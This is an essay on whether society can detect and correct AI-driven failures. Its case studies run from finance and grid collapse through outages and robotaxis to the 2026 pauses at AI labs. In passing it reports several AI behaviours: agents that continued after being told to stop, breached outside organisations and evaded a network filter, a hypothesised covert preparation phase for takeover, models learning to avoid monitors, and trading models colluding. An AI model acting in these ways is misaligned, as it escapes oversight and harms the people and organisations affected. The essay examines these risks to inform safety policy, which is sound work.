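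A bank can't easily have a circuit breaker, because blocking withdrawals confirms the fear that caused the run and leaves customers unable to pay their staff. In the run on Silicon Valley Bank, the weekend was the nearest thing to a halt. The bank closed on a Friday, and by Sunday evening the US government had promised to protect all its depositors. If the run had begun on a Monday, officials would have had to make that decision while other banks were open.

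### Do markets show that society adapts?

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say that when AI enters consequential new areas, "we can and must regulate them". They cite the circuit breakers introduced after the Flash Crash. (The institute has no connection with Knight Capital.)

Regulators acted quickly after the 2010 crash. The SEC approved trading pauses for individual stocks in June, about five weeks later, and the present price bands began to replace them in April 2013. The first market-wide circuit breakers were introduced in 1988, a year after the crash of October 1987. People in finance have repeatedly learned from its failures, and the futures pause that seems to have helped in 2010 existed because somebody had prepared for a sudden fall.

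But the new rules came after the failure, and the delay was tolerable because prices recovered within half an hour and exchanges could cancel the most absurd trades. People can learn this way only if the first serious failure stays below the damage threshold. The history of trading halts is good evidence that people will adapt to a survivable failure of an AI system, but it can't show that the first bad failure will be survivable.

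Regulation did not ensure that Knight had adequate limits, either. In November 2010 the SEC adopted the *market access rule*, which required brokers to have automatic limits that would block mistaken orders and orders above a preset amount of capital. Knight had to comply from July 2011. Its compliance department listed the firm's existing controls, checked that they worked as intended and concluded that the firm met the rule. The department did not consider what would happen if the order system malfunctioned, and a year later Knight still had no firm-wide limit that could stop its orders.

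Knight also had a smaller failure first, as Narayanan and Kapoor's continuity hypothesis would predict. In October 2011 one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to set live prices, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed the system that had failed but didn't check whether other systems could send mistaken orders, and ten months later it lost about 60 times as much.

### AI that trades and pays

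Most AI in financial markets still works within programs that people design. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) says that trading firms already use established methods, such as decision trees, to improve the predictions behind their trades. Some investment managers use generative AI to search sources such as social media for new strategies. The Bank had not seen widespread use of AI that trades autonomously, but thought it plausible in future. It also cited an International Monetary Fund report that found that more than half of the patents filed by high-frequency and algorithmic trading firms now relate to AI.

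The Bank worries that AI systems built on the same few models or datasets might hold similar investments and sell them at the same time. When the IMF asked people in the industry about the risks of generative AI in capital markets, herding and concentration ranked highest.

Suppose 100 firms each have a 5% chance of selling heavily on a given day. If they decide independently, the chance that 20 or more sell together is about one in ten million. If they all follow one model, the chance that all 100 sell is 5%, or one day in 20. Each firm is still no more likely to sell than before, so a regulator that checks firms one by one could miss the change.

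In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of a group of companies and regulators noted that firms using different models could still suffer related failures because they depend on the same services. Some members suggested defining circuit breakers in advance for the riskier uses.

The Bank also describes how AI could cause a crash without malfunctioning. A trading model might learn that it makes more money when markets are in turmoil, and then act to make turmoil more likely. Models might also learn to collude without their managers intending it or noticing. But better use of data could help firms avoid being surprised by price moves. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators for the G20, has also suggested that AI could make investments less alike by letting managers tailor them to each client.

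The evidence so far doesn't settle which effect will be larger. On 1 April 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, wrote to a parliamentary committee about plans to simulate AI agents trading with one another (Breeden 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). The Bank and its international partners want to find out when such agents herd and whether giving them different objectives would reduce it. The letter reports no results. Even a clear result would come from a simulated market, where nobody loses real money and the researchers choose which agents take part.

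The same letter says that financial firms haven't yet adopted generative AI or AI agents in a way that threatens the whole system, but that the risk could rise rapidly. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee asked for more work on agents in payments and markets. The Financial Stability Board made sound practices for AI adoption a priority for 2026.

By 30 June the Bank's position had changed. According to Seers (2026), it had insisted for years that existing rules were sufficient, but Breeden now said they "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". She also thought it unrealistic to rely on a person to oversee every action an agent takes. Her speech, *Agents of change*, covered both trading and payments. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* reports her warning that AI could amplify volatility in strained markets.

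Payments lack some of the protections that markets have. A payer generally can't cancel an instant payment after it goes through, and an agent that pays a fraudster 1,000 times doesn't move any price that an exchange could monitor. A company would need limits of its own, such as a maximum total per hour and a check that each payment matches a bill. Knight had no equivalent check to compare the orders leaving its system with those that had entered it. The limits would have to be outside the agent, since some agents have carried on after being told to stop. If companies also let agents manage their cash, a rumour about a bank could move deposits before any founder had read it.

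AI could also make faulty updates more common. Hedgeweek reports that in July 2026 the Bank expected wider use of AI to require more frequent software upgrades across finance, each adding to the risk of disruption. Knight's failure began with a routine upgrade that missed one server.

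## What happens when physical infrastructure is run automatically?

Exchanges could cancel the worst trades of the Flash Crash because a trade is an entry in a record, but a power cut cannot be undone that way. Machinery, which sceptics count among the slow parts of the world, is slow to build. But once engineers have installed and connected a switch, it opens in a fraction of a second, whether the signal comes from a person, a simple sensor or an AI system.

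### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, more than 50 million people in mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a page by the association of European grid operators, ENTSO-E, lists causes such as power oscillations, weak voltage control and the disconnection of power plants. AI did not cause the blackout, but the case is relevant because ordinary protection devices brought down two countries' grids in seconds.

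Grid operators have to keep voltage within a permitted range. Many power plants help hold it down by absorbing *reactive power*, which flows back and forth along the lines without doing useful work. Plants also have automatic devices that disconnect them if the voltage gets too high. This protects the plant's equipment, but a disconnected plant no longer absorbs reactive power, so the voltage rises for the remaining plants and more of them disconnect.

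ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing by the 49 experts who investigated, gives the times of the blackout's main steps to the second. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* covers the preceding minutes.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:22 | Power on the grid oscillates twice. Operators damp the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which also raises the voltage. |
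| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to climb in many places as large wind and solar plants reduce their output. |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, and the grid loses 355 megawatts (MW) of generation. |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect (727 MW). |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect (928 MW). |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. |
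| 12:33:21 | Protection devices cut the alternating-current lines to France. |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France stops carrying power. |

The Iberian grid began to lose synchronism 22 seconds after the first large disconnection and had lost its last link five seconds later.

Spain and Portugal both had automatic defences, which activated as designed. When generation falls short, the grid's frequency drops below its normal 50 hertz, and *load shedding* cuts off some customers to restore the balance. The frequency reached 48 hertz and load shedding began, according to a preliminary account by ENTSO-E (2025), but cutting off customers couldn't stop a collapse caused by excessive voltage. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) notes that it can make high voltage worse. EPRI is a US research institute, and two Spanish power companies with an interest in who is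 blamed, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review.

Operators had equipment that could have helped. *Shunt reactors* are large coils that absorb reactive power, and operators in Spain switch them manually. About 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had disconnected some of the rest minutes earlier, when the oscillations pulled the voltage down, and couldn't reconnect it in time. By EPRI's count, operators took more than a hundred manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning. The panel now recommends that grid operators automate the switching.

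Whether people had time to prevent the collapse depends on which event we count from. They had 22 seconds after the Granada disconnection. But the first significant voltage swings came two hours earlier, at about 10:30, and the panel's simulations suggest that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the collapse. If somebody had treated those swings as an emergency, there might have been time to bring more plants into service.

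The voltage readings did not clearly point to an emergency. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt (kV) lines to run at up to 435 kV, while the harmonised European limit is 420 kV. Some plants were only required to stay connected up to 435 kV, so there was almost no margin between a permitted voltage and one that shut plants down. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) describes the morning's swings as within the normal range, whereas EPRI puts some voltages in the emergency range. The Granada transformer disconnected when the main grid beside it was at only 417.9 kV, below even the European limit. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, maintains that it "did not fail", according to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026).

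People took over only after the grid had collapsed, and restoring the power took far longer than the collapse. Portugal's grid was fully back at 00:22 the next day, after nearly 12 hours, and Spain's at about 04:00, after more than 15. Spain's recovery took roughly two thousand times as long as the 27 seconds between the Granada disconnection and the loss of the last link. Most power stations need electricity to start, so operators drew on the links to France and Morocco and on a few plants that could start without outside power, known as a *black start*. Several regional attempts failed, and telephone systems broke down at power plants and distribution companies.

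### The Amazon outage

In October 2025, parts of the automation at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, interfered with one another. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an ordinary software defect and mentions no AI system.

DynamoDB is an AWS database that many other services rely on. One program regularly draws up a plan listing the addresses of the database's machines, and three independent copies of a second program write each plan into the internet's address system, so that losing one copy doesn't stop the updates. Late on 19 October, one copy was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it reached the database's main address, a newer plan was in place, and it overwrote that plan with its old one. Another copy, which was routinely deleting old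 plans, then deleted the one that had just been written, and every address for the database in AWS's Northern Virginia region disappeared.

New connections failed immediately, at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. The automation couldn't repair the empty record, so engineers had to. They took 50 minutes to trace the problem to the addresses and another hour and three-quarters to restore them. The event ended nearly twelve hours later, at 2:20 p.m. the next day.

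The after-effects took up most of that time. The system that manages AWS's servers had lost their registrations during the outage. When it tried to renew them all, the queue grew so long that attempts expired before they finished. AWS had no established procedure for this, so engineers limited incoming requests and restarted machines selectively. Later, an automatic health check began removing working equipment from service because some new machines hadn't yet received their network settings. Monitoring software detected this at 6:52 a.m., and engineers switched off the automatic removals at 9:36.

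People were able to take over from Amazon's automation, but slowly, by switching parts of it off. AWS also disabled the faulty address programs worldwide until it could fix them. It plans to limit how much capacity a single load balancer, which shares traffic among servers, can remove when health checks fail. This would add friction on purpose, much as market circuit breakers do.

### Driverless taxis in the dark

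On 20 December 2025, a substation fire in San Francisco cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, Fortune (2025) reported. Traffic lights went out, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis, which use AI to drive, stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes.

The cars' software already treated junctions with dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes a car sends a request for a person to confirm that its choice is safe. This had worked in smaller power cuts, but in this one so many requests arrived together that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for an answer. The outage also hit mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), which warned that robotaxis could lose contact with remote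 staff.

A hypothetical example shows how quickly such a backlog grows. Suppose 500 cars each send a request every two hours, and 20 staff can each answer two a minute. Staff then receive 250 requests an hour and could handle 2,400. If a blackout makes each car send a request every five minutes, 6,000 arrive in an hour. After that hour, 3,600 are still waiting, which would take staff 90 minutes to clear even if no more arrived. Response times measured on a normal day are therefore a poor guide to those when every machine needs help at once.

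The stalled cars also harmed people who weren't using them. The city's transport authority, SFCTA, reports that they delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters going to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. It counted more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Fortune put Waymo's fleet in the city at hundreds, so SFCTA's count may include some cars more than once. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve a car manually. Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis blocked others. Such jams are hard to clear if remote staff deal with each car separately.

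The power failed in San Francisco at about 1:09 p.m., according to ThaiCERT's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Service After Power Outage in San Francisco* (2025). Mission Local (2025) reported that Waymo announced a little after 7 p.m. that it had suspended its service. Noticing stalled cars on city streets doesn't take six hours. People could take over, but there were apparently too few of them. At a public hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how many remote staff it has for each car. Its remedy includes giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out.

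### Interlocks and manual control

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend using narrow automatic tools for tasks that need superhuman speed while people keep overall control. Under that arrangement, the need for speed is not by itself a reason to give authority to a general AI system.

One such tool is an *interlock*, a device that blocks an action unless a condition holds. A microwave oven won't run with its door open, and railway signalling won't give a train a green light into a route already set for another. Nuclear reactors have a related mechanism that shuts them down automatically. In many designs, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. If a sensor detects dangerous conditions, the magnets lose power and the rods fall in within seconds. Operators still decide when to start the reactor, how hard to run it and whether to restart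 it after a shutdown.

An interlock blocks a dangerous command whether it comes from a malfunctioning AI system or a tired operator. It works even if no one knows why something is going wrong. But it has to be independent of the AI system, with its own sensors and no settings that the system can change over the network.

Interlocks work best when the machine has a safe state to fall back on. A reactor has one as long as its cooling keeps running. Each Iberian power plant also had one, because disconnecting protected its equipment, but the grid needed the plants to stay connected. A stopped taxi may be safe for its passenger but dangerous for a patient in an ambulance stuck behind it. The main gap in the sceptics' reply is that a device that makes one machine safe can do harm when hundreds of machines do the same thing at once.

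People overseeing an automatic system can also override a safeguard that is working. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, emergency pumps started automatically to cool the reactor. The operators, misled by their instruments, thought the reactor held too much water and reduced the flow, and part of the core melted.

People can also operate infrastructure by hand when automation fails, and this has worked after an attack. In December 2015, hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and opened circuit breakers remotely, cutting off power to about 225,000 customers. Engineers drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within hours. They needed vehicles, equipment with manual controls and staff who knew how to use them. A company that removes any of these because its automation is reliable may not notice the loss until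 the automation fails.

### How much does AI control now?

Most of the automation that runs power, water and industry follows fixed rules, as the protection devices in Spain did. The clearest exception is transport, where Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver by December 2025. Remote staff dealt only with the cases the software referred to them.

AI directly controls some industrial equipment in confined settings. Google has let an AI system adjust the cooling in some of its data centres since 2018. Its instructions must fall within safety limits set by operators, who can take back control at any time, and the local control system checks them again before acting. In Japan, a chemical company let a learning algorithm run part of a distillation process for 35 days in 2022 and later adopted it permanently. Both are close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend,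 because each system does one job within limits it can't change.

In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain and several other countries published joint principles for using AI in *operational technology*, the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies advise operators not to rely on large language models for safety decisions, to keep people involved in decisions, and to design systems that fail safely. They also warn that staff who depend on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it stops working. The EU's AI Act also provides for human oversight of high-risk AI in critical infrastructure.

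These documents set out what operators should do, but there is much less evidence about what they actually do. The Census surveys don't show what the AI controls. The known cases suggest that direct control by AI is still rare outside transport, which supports the sceptics for now.

### What removing a human check costs

Operators who automate further usually do so after the AI system has proved accurate. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, show why accuracy isn't enough. They write the expected loss from each decision as

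expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given a failure and the level of automation) × average severity of the harm.

Testing and better models reduce the first term. The second depends on whether anything stops a bad decision before it takes effect, so removing a human check raises it even if the model stays the same.

At a hypothetical waterworks, an AI system adjusts the pumps 100 times a day, and one adjustment in 1,000 is dangerous. An operator and the plant's interlocks together stop 95% of the dangerous adjustments, while the interlocks alone would stop 60%. Each dangerous adjustment that gets through costs $200,000 on average. With the operator, the expected loss is 0.001 × 0.05 × $200,000 = $10 per adjustment, or $1,000 a day.

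| Dangerous adjustments | Expected daily loss with the operator | Without the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 | $8,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 | $800 |

Removing the operator makes the loss eight times as large in both rows. If operators cost $2,000 a day, the company should keep them in the first row, because they save $7,000. In the second row they save only $700, so a company that watches its costs will remove them once the model improves. That may be reasonable if the average is right and the company pays for all the harm. It is bad for the town if the rare worst case is poisoned water, because the company's liability may be far smaller than the damage.

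Srivastava and Sah score automation by the weakest of three safeguards: who makes the decision, how easily people can override it and how quickly they detect a failure. By that standard, a control room full of people with 22 seconds to act counts as highly automated. The theory has not yet had a real test. In their main illustration, Knight Capital, they infer a 98% chance of failure from a single loss, but one event isn't enough to establish that figure. They also assume that the level of automation doesn't change how often the system fails, though they acknowledge that it might.

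The formula also leaves out harm from the check itself. It counts a loss only when the AI system makes a mistake, but a Waymo car that had correctly judged a junction safe to cross could still block an ambulance while it waited for confirmation. Asking for confirmation less often should shorten the queues in the next blackout, but a person is then less likely to catch the mistake if a car misjudges a dark junction.

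## Do slow failures get corrected?

Most of the failures described so far were over within days. The sceptics' fourth premise, that people correct a failure once they see it, matters most for harm that takes years, because people then have time to respond. But they may disagree about the cause, or agree and still find the system too useful to switch off.

### Harm that is hard to trace

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast social media with self-driving cars, where a crash damages the company's reputation at once. Social media companies use AI recommendation algorithms to choose what people see. Critics blame these algorithms for many social ills, but researchers still disagree about how much harm they do. Competition from TikTok pushed other companies to rely on recommendations more heavily, and regulators were slow to act.

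Regulators had years to act on social media, but there was no agreement about what had gone wrong. Small effects on many people are hard to prove. Suppose a chatbot raises each user's yearly chance of a spell of depression from 10% to 10.5%. Among 100 million users, that is 500,000 extra cases a year. A researcher would still have to compare about 58,000 users with 58,000 similar non-users to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the effect from luck. The two groups might also differ in ways the researcher hadn't measured. Once nearly everyone uses the chatbot, there are too few non-users left to compare.

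Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others social media. They want governments to gather evidence and require transparency early, before companies and users have settled into harmful habits. That would help, but correction then depends on somebody starting that work before the harm is obvious. Correction was slow even in transport. They point out that people have had more than a century to develop safety standards for it, and that in the early decades of the car people did not consider safety the manufacturer's job.

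### Harm that adds up

A slow disaster might also have no single cause to find. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts *decisive* risk, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with *accumulative* risk, in which AI systems in different places cause limited disruptions that spread through connected parts of the economy, politics and the military. The disruptions make one another worse, and society gradually loses its ability to recover. Eventually, a shock that it could once have survived causes a collapse it can't reverse.

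Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and fabricated media have made rational public debate almost impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow, but distrust and domestic crises keep governments from cooperating, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

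On this view, the damage threshold falls over time. Suppose a society can recover from a shock of up to 100 units and loses five units of that capacity every year. It could survive a shock of 60 units during the first eight years, but not afterwards. People would have had eight years to respond, though only someone measuring the society's resilience would have known it. Once the shock arrived, they would have as little time as in any fast failure.

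Kasirzadeh therefore proposes a network of bodies that watch for accumulating risk, as financial regulators do. She accepts that nobody yet knows which early signs would show that a society was close to the threshold. She also gives no timescale, so we can't use her hypothesis to estimate how much time there would be to respond.

Narayanan and Kapoor think accumulative risks are extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. They also note that Kasirzadeh's account still relies heavily on hostile actors, and the trigger in her scenario is a deliberate attack. She considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing Covid-19, which disrupted economies everywhere. But most economies recovered from Covid-19, so it supports her claim about how disruption spreads better than her claim that the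 damage could be permanent.

### Harm without a malfunction

*Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI system rebelled. It claims that economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they needed human participation. If machines can do the work more cheaply, that need disappears. A company that keeps its human staff then loses business to one that replaces them, and a government that no longer depends on its citizens' labour has less reason to look after them.

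The pressures also reinforce one another. Voters might ask the state to protect their jobs, but companies that profit from automation would press it to allow automation. People could see this happening and still fail to stop it, because anyone who held back alone would fall behind. This directly challenges the fourth premise, because noticing the problem wouldn't give anyone the means to correct it.

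Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that if the harm is gradual, people will understand it better as it develops and, with powerful AI to help them, can respond more effectively than they could today. He also doubts that everyone would lose power. People would still own the companies and could tax whatever the AI systems earned, so wealth would probably end up with a small group of humans. He can't see how the few dozen people in charge of the leading governments and AI companies would lose control if their own AI systems warned them truthfully. He guesses that technically aligned AI disempowering all humans is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

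Davidson describes these as rough notes. His reply offers limited comfort to most people, who would lose their influence whether it passed to machines or to a few dozen humans. It also depends on governments enforcing property rights and collecting taxes on the public's behalf, which Kulveit and colleagues expect them to have less and less reason to do.

He also gives a version of the argument that he finds more convincing. In it, about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller firms compete for customers, who come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down long-term risks. A minority still want the truth, but others treat their warnings as an attack. The information people need is available, and they have years to use it, but most don't want it. This is plausible, since the people in OpenAI's small trial of its flattering model liked it.

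Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, for leaving out popular resistance. Their accounts include feedback that worsens the harm but none that limits it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, unions in the creative industries have gone on strike over AI. Jedlička also expects the United States, Europe and China to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which would make a uniform worldwide decline unlikely.

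The history of resistance makes it very likely that some people would object, but it doesn't show that they would succeed. By Jedlička's own account, the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived. He expects conflict between people whose living depends on AI and people it displaces, which might slow the harm or add to it. Differences between countries look more promising. If one country keeps people in roles that another automates, researchers can compare the results, which they couldn't easily do with social media.

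### Preparing in secret

A system trying to take power would have a reason to avoid being noticed. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a *covert preparation phase*, in which an AI system conceals its aims while it gains strength and acts openly only when it no longer needs secrecy. In that case, years of physical and social friction would lengthen the detection delay, but the response window might still be only a few days.

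How much the years of preparation help depends on how likely people are to discover the preparation. If it takes 24 months and people need three months to stop it, they have to discover it in the first 21 months.

| Chance of discovery each month | Discovered in time, 24-month preparation | Discovered in time, 48-month preparation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | 90% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 20% |

Doubling the available time helps a great deal if the system's preparations are fairly visible, but if the system hides them well, people will probably miss them even over four years.

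Sceptics reply that large preparations are hard to hide because they need suppliers, helpers and often new buildings. They also expect AI to help people catch deception. A plan that used only existing computers and accounts would leave fewer traces, so stopping it would depend mostly on catching the deception.

Recent experience with detecting misbehaviour is discouraging. In its assessment of the incidents in which its models breached outside organisations, Anthropic says its audits before release "did not warn us" of such severe misalignment in the models. The company has since added tests for this behaviour, but says that the most worrying behaviour is still difficult to find before release and that monitoring gets harder to improve as models advance. Nobody has shown that these models were hiding a long-term plan, and an audit that missed their behaviour would be even less likely to catch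 a model that was hiding one.

Penalising a model in training whenever a monitor catches it misbehaving may also teach it to avoid the monitor rather than to behave. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August 2026, says the company modified a new monitoring tool to avoid giving its models this incentive. The modification may work, but a fall in the number of alerts wouldn't be enough to show that, because alerts would also fall if the models had learned to avoid the monitor.

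### Slow institutions and costly switches

Friction also slows the people who have to respond. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse predict that institutions won't keep pace with technology. They ask the reader to imagine the past century with the same technological change but everyone awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. People would have less time to understand each development and would make more mistakes. If technology moved ten times as fast as it does now, a law that took three years to pass would come after 30 years' worth of change at today's pace.

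A harm that develops slowly in calendar time could therefore still develop faster than a parliament can respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI advisers might help significantly, but that good decisions would still depend on how fast people think. They suggest doing some of the work in advance, for example by designing institutions and removing rules that needlessly stop governments from using advanced AI. Their argument depends on a dramatic acceleration that Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect. But Narayanan and Kapoor agree that slow regulation is a problem even if AI spreads no faster than it does now.

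The longer people use a system, the harder it is for them to stop. In June 2026, Anthropic opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations, then withdrew its Mythos 5 model later that month on government orders. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports the trouble this caused customers. Josh Kamdjou, who runs the email security company Sublime Security, said that access to the model didn't necessarily need restricting yet. Many of these customers could have used the model for a few weeks at most. A hospital that had built its records and staffing around an AI system for ten years would object much more strongly.

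Suppose a system does $1 billion of harm a year, and doing without it would cost $2 billion a year. If the harm grows by 20% a year and the cost of doing without it by 40%, then after five years the harm is about $2.5 billion a year and the cost nearly $11 billion. The harm has more than doubled, but the case for switching the system off is weaker. Keeping it on may be the right decision if these figures cover everything that matters. But they leave out whether the harm is approaching a point where nobody can undo it, and if it is, keeping the system on is the wrong decision.

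Sceptics can reply that slow adoption makes it easier to stop using an AI system in the early years, when people should be finding the first faults. Organisations can also make stopping easier by using several suppliers and keeping staff who can do the work by hand. Both measures cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong, so a company under pressure to cut costs is likely to drop them.

### Races that regulation ended

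The best historical evidence for the fourth premise comes from industries in which companies competed by neglecting safety. Narayanan and Kapoor list American clothing factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mines and aviation. Customers and workers couldn't easily judge how safe a company was, so careful companies gained little, and much of the cost of accidents fell on other people. Regulators changed this through inspections, legal liability and labelling. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies stopped competing this way once they had to bear the cost of poor safety.

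These cases show that competition doesn't always prevent correction, which is an important reply to Kulveit and colleagues. But people could see a burnt factory or an exploded boiler and knew who owned it. Correction was also slow. The US Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838, but boilers kept exploding, and it passed a much stronger law only in 1852. Society could survive 14 more years of steamboat accidents. The list also includes only races that regulation ended, so it can't show how often regulation fails.

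People sometimes react very strongly to failures. Narayanan and Kapoor note that nuclear accidents hurt people near the plants and provoked a backlash that severely limited nuclear power in many countries. They use this to argue that countries have no obvious reason to race each other into unsafe uses of AI, because each would suffer most of the harm from its own accidents. The argument works for an AI system that runs a local hospital, but less well for one that can attack computers abroad.

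### The pauses of 2026

A more direct test came in August and September 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their own work. Much of that work was *reinforcement learning* (RL), which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's first pause to its agents' attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's safety rules. Reuters reports that Anthropic paused some work after its models' three breaches of outside organisations, which it blamed on a test environment run by another company.

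| Who paused | What they paused | What triggered it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | RL on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face attack and evidence about Astra | After two weeks, with better isolation and monitoring |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | The same | OpenAI restarted it on 28 August under new safety requirements |
| Anthropic | Cybersecurity tests of unreleased models by outside organisations | The three breaches | After several weeks, with new safeguards |
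| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL on unreleased models | The same | Most RL had resumed by 31 August, but some high-risk work was still waiting for review or better monitoring |
| OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | An agent evaded a network filter on 20 September | OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives some of the details of the first OpenAI pause. During the wait, the company ran smaller training runs to test its safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The Press Trust of India (September 2026) linked the last pause to the filter incident, but the Associated Press linked it to the summer's incidents, in which agents had probed US government websites.

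These pauses support the sceptics. Both companies stopped valuable work after failures that did limited damage, despite commercial pressure to continue. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that both were preparing for expected stock market listings and that a pause could delay new models. When OpenAI slowed work on Astra in early August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI might be the first leading developer to commit to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk. In February, Anthropic had weakened its pledge to pause.

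But the safeguards that ended the first pause did not prevent the next incident. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, and 23 days later an agent in a training run got past its network filter. OpenAI responded with a broader pause. Correction might normally work this way, with each failure revealing another weakness. But it works only while the failures stay small, and a company that restarts after every fix is relying on the next failure to be small too.

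Outsiders also knew little about the pauses while they were happening. In mid-August, Axios contrasted OpenAI, which had paused, with Anthropic, which insisted that its safety measures were strong enough that it didn't need to slow down. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic revealed on 31 August that it had paused some work too. The companies decided what to stop and when to start again, and nobody outside could have judged at the time whether the response was adequate.

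Most of the paused work involved models that customers weren't yet using, so nobody had to shut down a hospital system or a payment service. Investigators could trace the incidents to one company, and the victims were known. The pauses therefore don't show what a developer would do about a harm that researchers disputed, or one to which a dozen companies each contributed a little. They also lasted only weeks, and a company that would accept a two-week delay might not accept a two-year one while a rival kept training.

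### When correction is likely

People are likely to correct a slow failure when they can see it, trace it to a source and stop it without much expense or effort, and when somebody has the duty and the power to act.

| Case | Visible? | Traceable? | Cheap to stop? | Someone responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car crashes | Yes | Yes | Fairly, since few people depend on the cars | The company and its regulators |
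| OpenAI's agents in 2026 | Yes, after a delay | Yes | Yes, before release | OpenAI |
| Social media | Partly | Disputed | No, companies' income depends on it | Disputed |
| Covert preparation | Only if traces reach someone who understands them | Perhaps | Early on | Whoever runs the system, if they know |
| Gradual disempowerment | Yes, in pieces | To competition in general | No, whoever stops first loses | Nobody in particular |

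People corrected or restrained the first two cases, and regulators were slow to respond to social media. Nobody has yet had to correct covert preparation or gradual disempowerment on the scale described in the papers.

Incident reporting can make a harm more visible, and a law can require someone to stop it. But evidence of a slow harm takes years to collect, and stopping a system tends to become more disruptive during that time as people come to depend on it.
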